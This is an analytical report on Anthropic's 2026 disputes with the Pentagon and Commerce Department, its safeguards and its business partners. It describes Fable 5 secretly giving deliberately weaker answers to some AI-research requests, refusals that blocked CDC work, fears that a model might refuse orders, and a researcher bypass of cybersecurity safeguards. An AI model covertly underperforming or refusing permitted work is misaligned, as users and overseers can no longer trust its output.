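For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, but Lin found that it had not proved this. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of sanctimonious rhetoric. In his memo, Michael repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The same two restrictions had been in force for about two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic clearances, and no official had recorded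 a supply-chain concern about the company before March 2.

The hostile language in the posts and the memo is better evidence of retaliation than the timing, which is less decisive than Lin suggested. She stressed that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had threatened the designation on February 24, two days before that statement, and had tied it to the contract clause. Lin answered that the quarrel had already been in the news for weeks and that no one had raised a supply-chain risk while it was private.

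She also relied on signs that officials still wanted to work with Anthropic. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and briefed several agencies on it. Senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei on April 17. According to news reports in the court file, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use Mythos.

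Michael's email would make sense if the Pentagon's main worry had been the contract. An agreement on all lawful uses would have solved that problem, and the designation may have been a way to apply pressure. The email makes much less sense if he feared that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its software, because a company planning sabotage could sign the clause and do it anyway. The government also told Lin that the risk of secret changes existed regardless of its contractual rights, which makes the email even harder to reconcile with that fear. The talks about Mythos are weaker evidence of what Hegseth believed in March, since they came later and involved other officials, but they show that the break with the Pentagon never cut Anthropic off from the whole government.

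Lin found that the designation also broke the statute. In her reading, § 3252 is about covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and a supplier who openly argues over contract terms is doing nothing of the kind. She found several procedural failures as well:

- Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- His letters to Congress omitted the required discussion of alternatives.
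- Michael wrote the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He was also the official negotiating with Anthropic.
- He completed it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

Lin held that the government violated due process by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity". Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

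### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quoted the panel weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In the text published by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel also said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. It later answered the free speech question along the same lines.

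At the May 19 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, and Henderson dissented.

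Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. He gave three main reasons. Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. And a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left Pentagon officials unsure that the model would do what they needed.

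Claude might refuse an order because Anthropic openly trained it to refuse such orders. This danger involves no secret tampering, unlike the sabotage that Lin spent much of her opinion on. Katsas described Claude's constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic trains it to follow, and quoted Amodei on giving the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Such descriptions, which Anthropic uses to reassure the public, helped to explain in this case why a general might worry.

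Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that AI models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the president and the secretary must balance that risk against others (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

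The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had given prompt notice and then a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The company told the court on June 4 that it had received an answer, and the judges later joined a second petition to the first, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

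Henderson disagreed with the majority over the definition of a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic met it, but that was the majority's position, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not". Her objection at the hearing also suggests she thought Anthropic did not meet the definition.

The majority was right that a built-in refusal can cause trouble whatever the maker's motives. Its reading is hard to limit to Anthropic, because other frontier labs also train their models to refuse some requests. A supplier could now be excluded for a safety feature it openly advertises. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, called the precedent troubling, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of greater uncertainty for contractors.

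### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions. In August, Lin struck down the § 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion, which is enough by itself to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems despite Lin's ruling. The September decision did not revive the wider boycott.

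The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains part of the disagreement over the statutes, but not the disagreement over the Constitution. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for largely the same reasons, yet Lin saw retaliation for speech where the majority saw a failed contract negotiation. Lin was also ruling on the two posts themselves, which contain the most openly punitive language. Still, a higher court might well decide that one of these accounts is wrong. Neither court has to follow the other, since a San Francisco judge is bound by the Ninth Circuit.

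Party politics does not fully explain how the judges divided. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented.

### What defense contractors must do

The label bars contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The chief information officer's March memo applied the ban to all contracts with the defense industry and called for including it in current and future agreements. Contractors may deal freely with Anthropic outside that work. For example, a company that builds radar for the Air Force could use Claude in its payroll department or on a project for an airline, but could not build it into the radar's software.

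Work that Claude only helped to produce is harder to judge, such as a program that contains no AI model but that an engineer wrote partly with Claude two years ago. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on Anthropic-assisted work already in their products. The associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies redesigning what they sell to the government. A cautious contractor would probably avoid using Claude for anything it delivers to the Pentagon.

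Civilian agencies have more freedom. The Treasury, the State Department and several others started dropping Claude within days of Trump's post, but Lin later barred agencies from carrying out his order. Agencies can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

The episode worried some of Anthropic's commercial customers, and more than 100 companies contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic predicted that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and would cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

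The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures since March. The growth is better evidence about the narrower exclusion that survived, the § 4713 designation, which stayed in force after April 8. Anthropic's valuation still rose in May. The company could evidently withstand losing the Pentagon's business, but it might not have withstood a boycott by every company that sells to the military, since those include the large cloud providers that distribute Claude.

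### Where the appeals stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November. The request did not lift the exclusion, so Claude was still barred from Pentagon systems when Anthropic sold its shares.

In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin has since replaced the temporary injunction with a permanent one, so appealing the March order alone would achieve little. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal her final ruling too.

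### Whether Anthropic's limits endangered operations

There was little evidence that Claude's restrictions had ever interfered with government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC had been dissatisfied with the result. A safety limit did obstruct a legitimate user in this case, but the user was a health agency, and the product had stricter rules than Claude Gov.

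Few details of the dispute over a military operation are public. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a company that supplies the military with software. The government's record does not show whether the executive's doubts were about Claude's ability to do the job, the operation's legality or its morality. Michael did not describe any attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin considered the episode a poor basis for predicting sabotage, while Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about what might happen next time.

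The military seems to have kept using Claude after the break. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* cites multiple accounts that it was still Central Command's primary AI tool during the strikes on Iran. Officers reportedly used it through Palantir's Maven system to assess intelligence and identify targets, because it was too deeply integrated to remove. If those accounts are correct, Anthropic's two limits did not keep Claude out of a major war, and the military had become so dependent on one supplier that Hegseth had a legitimate reason to care about its terms.

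The government filed its entire administrative record for the § 3252 designation on the public docket, so the record contained no classified incidents that could have justified more alarm than the public ones. Lin found no concrete reason in it to believe that Anthropic had interfered with an operation or planned to.

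## The June 2026 export order and relations with other governments

The Pentagon's ban left Anthropic free to sell Claude to most other customers, but in June 2026 a second department briefly stopped the company from supplying its two newest models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer that night, and Fable did not return until July 1. Allied countries lost access too, and at least one of their governments lobbied to get it back.

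### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

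Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, used interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides to reconstruct what followed. Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-driven attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. On June 12 officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10.

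Officials were uneasy before Jassy called. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news accounts named, denied any link with China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported those concerns as a second motive for the limits.

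Worry about China would help explain why the order covered Mythos, which never had all the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed in Fable. The weakness in those safeguards may have prompted the order but been only part of the reason for it.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

Lutnick required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever they were. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The license requirement therefore applied to a French engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa as it did to a customer in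 Paris, and it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to suspend access for everyone. Checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many businesses build Claude into internal tools, which may automatically send a foreign employee's request to the model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

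### The legal basis

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, confidentially and immediately, that it needs a license for a particular export, without public rulemaking. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig called the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

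Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia. He warned of an unacceptable risk that such users would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that his order covered people of every foreign nationality and that he did not identify the military uses he had in mind.

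Lawyers disagreed about whether he had the authority. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order more plausible on its face than the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, because export law covers intangible technology. But Fable is a closed model, so a user abroad receives only its answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to such use.

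The Harvard Law Review essay was more skeptical. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as releasing it. The department's best reply may be that foreign labs can distill a model through ordinary use, so access gives them nearly as much as a copy would. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this argument, because it had often warned about such distillation itself.

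No judge ruled on the export order. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick to share the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. The export order left no court record like the one from the Pentagon dispute, so most of what is known about it comes from leaked letters, Anthropic's posts and anonymous officials.

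### How serious the weakness was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and its results minor. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass. The company objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, and said that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* later compared this reasoning with the case for open-weight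 models that Anthropic declined to endorse in July.

Anthropic gave more detail on June 30, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It acknowledged a more worrying result that its first statement had not mentioned. But it had also tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and all of them reproduced that result. One was Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model.

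Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it tested, and other researchers could check the claim. The administration published no technical evidence. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), one signatory, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, said that taking the models away hurt defenders as well as attackers.

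Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon found. Officials could still reasonably fear that a small bypass might lead to a larger one, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards. How much of that risk the public should bear is a political question. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted this done under a law with clear standards, which the June order lacked.

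### Whether Anthropic refused to cooperate

The two sides also gave incompatible accounts of what happened on June 12. The table draws on Rozenshtein, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and Anthropic's statement.

| Point in dispute | Administration officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
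|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes |
| Evidence | A credible partner had demonstrated a grave weakness | The first call contained no details, and officials later gave only verbal evidence |
| Response | Anthropic brushed off the concern and refused to fix or withdraw the model | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |
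| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic claimed he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Almost everyone who described the calls was anonymous. Sacks spoke under his own name, but he had been attacking Anthropic since at least the previous October.

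Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked, since the model was still running when Lutnick's letter arrived, almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. The company could still have been willing to repair Fable, but officials who thought the danger was urgent would have taken this as a refusal. Anthropic also had some reason to be surprised. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

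### How access returned

Lutnick reopened access in two steps. In the first, on June 26, he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

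On June 30 he removed the license requirement for both models. Frenkel and Swanson reported in The New York Times that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

In its own post, Anthropic also promised federal evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily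 strong. If so, the department's own experts had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order suggested.

Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos at first returned only to US organizations. Anthropic's foreign partners did not regain access to it when the export controls ended, and the company was still negotiating with the government about this.

Washington also put pressure on OpenAI. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that it had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable. The administration was becoming stricter with frontier labs generally, but it gave Anthropic a binding order and threatened it with prosecution, rather than making a request as it did with OpenAI.

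### A ban on supply and a ban on use

The Pentagon, as a buyer, barred Claude from its own systems and contracts. Commerce stopped Anthropic from supplying anyone who lacked approval, which in practice cut off customers who had no complaint about the company. The outage is therefore not evidence that customers were turning away from Anthropic. The two departments also had nearly opposite objections. The Pentagon thought Anthropic withheld too much from the military, while Commerce thought it had released too much to the public.

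The order proves that senior officials were willing to switch off Anthropic's best products three days after launch, and that they did not trust the company to handle a warning on its own. It does not prove that the weakness was dangerous, because Lutnick could issue it without a public finding of fact. It also does not establish that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to expel the company, but another department issued the order and lifted it after 18 days. A government determined to ruin Anthropic probably would not have settled so fast. The settlement is weak evidence of restored trust, because it left Anthropic dependent on Lutnick's continued approval.

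### Governments outside the United States

The order showed how much some foreign governments wanted Anthropic's models. Britain lobbied for an exemption the following weekend, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defense. The order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted.

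Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" in depending on a single provider. His warning was a reason to buy from several suppliers, perhaps including Anthropic. Some Europeans feared that Washington had built a switch to use against them, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* rejected that reading. In either case, the distrust was mainly of American control over the technology. It could still hurt Anthropic, since a government that wants independence from Washington has a reason to avoid every American lab.

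Safety testing is better evidence than summit remarks because it requires regular cooperation. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading labs voluntarily let it examine their models before release. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing. The omission looked worse because the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, presented the omission as Anthropic's choice.

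The British government indicated that its relationship with Anthropic was intact. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute had recently published a report on unsanctioned behavior by AI agents running on Mythos 5, so the collaboration had evidently continued despite some unwelcome findings.

A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until US officials had examined them. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to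 US organizations and that it was working with the government to extend access abroad. It is unclear from the reports whether the request came before the September 1 launch. If it did, Anthropic was putting its own government's wishes ahead of a foreign partner's, which suggests closer ties with Washington rather than hostility toward London.

The charge that Anthropic was isolated from governments therefore does not hold for Britain. There is less evidence about other countries. Anthropic held a software developer conference in Bengaluru in February and a press conference in Seoul during the June shutdown. These events show that it was seeking business in India and South Korea, but they don't show what officials there thought of it.

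On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute would keep its access to new models before release, after Britain worked with the US to preserve it. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

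## Product launches and terms of use that angered partners and developers

During the summer of 2026, foreign governments were trying to keep their access to Claude, while some software companies that already built on it were trying to depend on it less. The companies were reacting to specific decisions by Anthropic, beginning with the launch of a design tool in April. Anthropic kept the tool but later reversed, at least in part, two other decisions that had angered customers.

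### Claude Design and Figma

Figma, the design software company, was also an Anthropic customer. In a case study Anthropic published, an engineer on one of Figma's products said earlier AI models "were intelligent, but they definitely lacked taste". Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and until recently Anthropic's chief product officer, sat on Figma's board.

Krieger resigned from Figma's board on April 14. Three days later Anthropic announced Claude Design, a tool for making graphic designs with Claude. Anthropic Labs, which Krieger co-leads, built the tool, according to *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma* (Konrad, 2026). Figma's shares fell more than 7% on the day of the announcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

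Dylan Field made his remark about Anthropic not being "consistently candid" the following Monday. He called Krieger "awesome on the board" and objected to what Anthropic had told Figma, not to its entry into the market. The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, as summarized in The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, later reported that Anthropic had asked Figma, Canva and other companies to act as partners weeks before the launch. Just before the release, Anthropic added enough features to put Claude Design in direct competition with them. Figma then pulled out of the partnership.

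If this account is right, Figma spent weeks discussing one product, and Anthropic then announced a different one. Anthropic may have misjudged the effect rather than set out to deceive anyone. Software changes quickly before a launch, and Konrad reported that Anthropic had not expected a quarrel. But the timing of Krieger's resignation suggests that he, at least, foresaw a conflict of interest before the announcement.

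The damage to Figma's business was less obvious than the damage to the relationship. Walter and Woolery (2026), who host a design podcast, tried the tool for a few days and found that it had trouble with layouts that must adapt to different screens. They did not consider it a "Figma killer (yet)", but thought it could take some of the market later in the year. A one-day fall of 7% accounts for little of the decline in Figma's market value, which had peaked at $56.3 billion after its 2025 share sale and later dropped below $10 billion, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*.

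Other software companies took the launch as a warning. Sarah Sachs of Notion said the whole industry had learned a lot from it, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Journal's article.

### Why a supplier is feared as a competitor

A company that sells AI models to thousands of software firms can learn a lot about their markets from what it bills them. Suppose that startups selling legal research tools doubled their use of Claude in three months. Anthropic would know, probably before most investors did, that demand for such tools was growing, without reading any prompts. It would still know how much the startups spent even if a contract stopped it from storing customers' data, such as the questions lawyers asked.

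Anthropic can also undercut its customers. A startup pays Anthropic's list price for each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure use. For Fable 5, that was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. When Anthropic builds a competing product, it pays only the cost of running the model. It can also give its own developers a new model before anyone else, or bar customers from using the model for certain purposes.

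The coding startup Cursor was an Anthropic customer when Anthropic launched its own programming tool, Claude Code, which eventually passed both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue, according to The Decoder. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist on Cursor's board, wrote in April that it was "only a matter of time" before model makers kept the most powerful models for themselves. Quinn Slack, a longtime Anthropic customer who runs the coding startup Amp, said that a single winner in the model race could "push around and stomp their customers".

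Both men have money in companies that compete with Claude Code, so their alarm is unsurprising, but Slack's condition is important. A supplier with no serious rivals can treat customers badly and keep them. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and the makers of open-weight models all wanted Anthropic's customers, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to restrain itself. Users may also gain when a supplier enters a market, if its product is better or cheaper.

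### Fable 5's undisclosed limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card disclosed that Fable would, without telling the user, give deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI models. Fable's filters for cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, openly passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash to the hidden limits began within hours.

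In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. He believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced limits of this kind.

Few people would have noticed any difference in their answers, but because the limits were secret, the problem was larger than the estimate suggests. A programmer who got a poor answer could not tell whether Fable was incapable of a better one, had misinterpreted the question or had been deliberately limited. Researchers who measure AI models had the same difficulty. Critics feared that the limits would interfere with benchmarking and public-interest research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

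*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described how the testing firm Vals AI tested Fable on graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. When Vals counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Vals could report both scores because Fable's filters were visible and it could see the refusals. If Fable had quietly given worse answers instead, Vals would have had one low score and no explanation for it.

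The critics included people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and suspected that Anthropic had handled AI research differently to protect its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back medical researchers who need help with AI.

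Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. He thought this would not slow progress at the frontier and would widen the gap in power between Anthropic and everyone else.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the restriction. The company was concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore the terms. This reasoning is coherent, but a company worried only about competition could adopt the same policy, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

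Anthropic gave in late on June 10, announcing that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers who connect their own software to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said, and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so Anthropic would have needed more time to make one robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, with fewer false alarms, and let the company release Fable sooner. In other words, Anthropic had accepted some dishonesty toward a small group of users in exchange for a faster launch and less inconvenience for the rest.

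The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, so Howard's objection still applied. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, was more forgiving. It called the hidden limits a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours, and argued that the company had "fully legitimate reasons" for not wanting its model to help others build frontier models.

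According to The Decoder, developers' worries also went beyond AI research to the fear that Anthropic might one day restrict even basic features of AI-powered apps to benefit its own products. The June policy did not do this, but developers had seen Anthropic weaken answers without telling users, so they had less reason to assume that it would announce the next restriction clearly.

### The end of zero data retention

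Anthropic also introduced a data storage requirement with Fable 5, which affected far more companies. It required 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform, including its cloud partners' services. Some business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their inputs or outputs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told businesses that the requirement overrode the agreements they had negotiated and that they could not opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying with older models. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

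Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Each looks like an isolated oddity unless the provider keeps them long enough to see them together. The same is true of a long espionage campaign split into harmless-looking tasks.

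The written policy allows exceptions to the spokesperson's assurance to the Journal that employees could not read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic records each instance in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It may keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

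Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would. That promise answers the fear that a customer's prompts would teach Claude to replace the customer, but it could not help a law firm whose clients forbid it to leave their documents with any other company.

Within a day, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new terms, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic in programming tools, worried that confidential information might reach a rival during a safety investigation. Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not send sensitive data to a model that stored it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that such firms had been unable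 to adopt the new models.

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course "because they'll see it in the revenue". Anthropic did so on September 1 with a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data for misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic does not charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

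Anthropic said it had designed the safeguard with more than 100 customers, including Wells Fargo, Mastercard and Salesforce, and had talked with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers would probably not have spent months helping with the design if they had lost all confidence in Anthropic. But Anthropic consulted the companies only after it had imposed the original rule.

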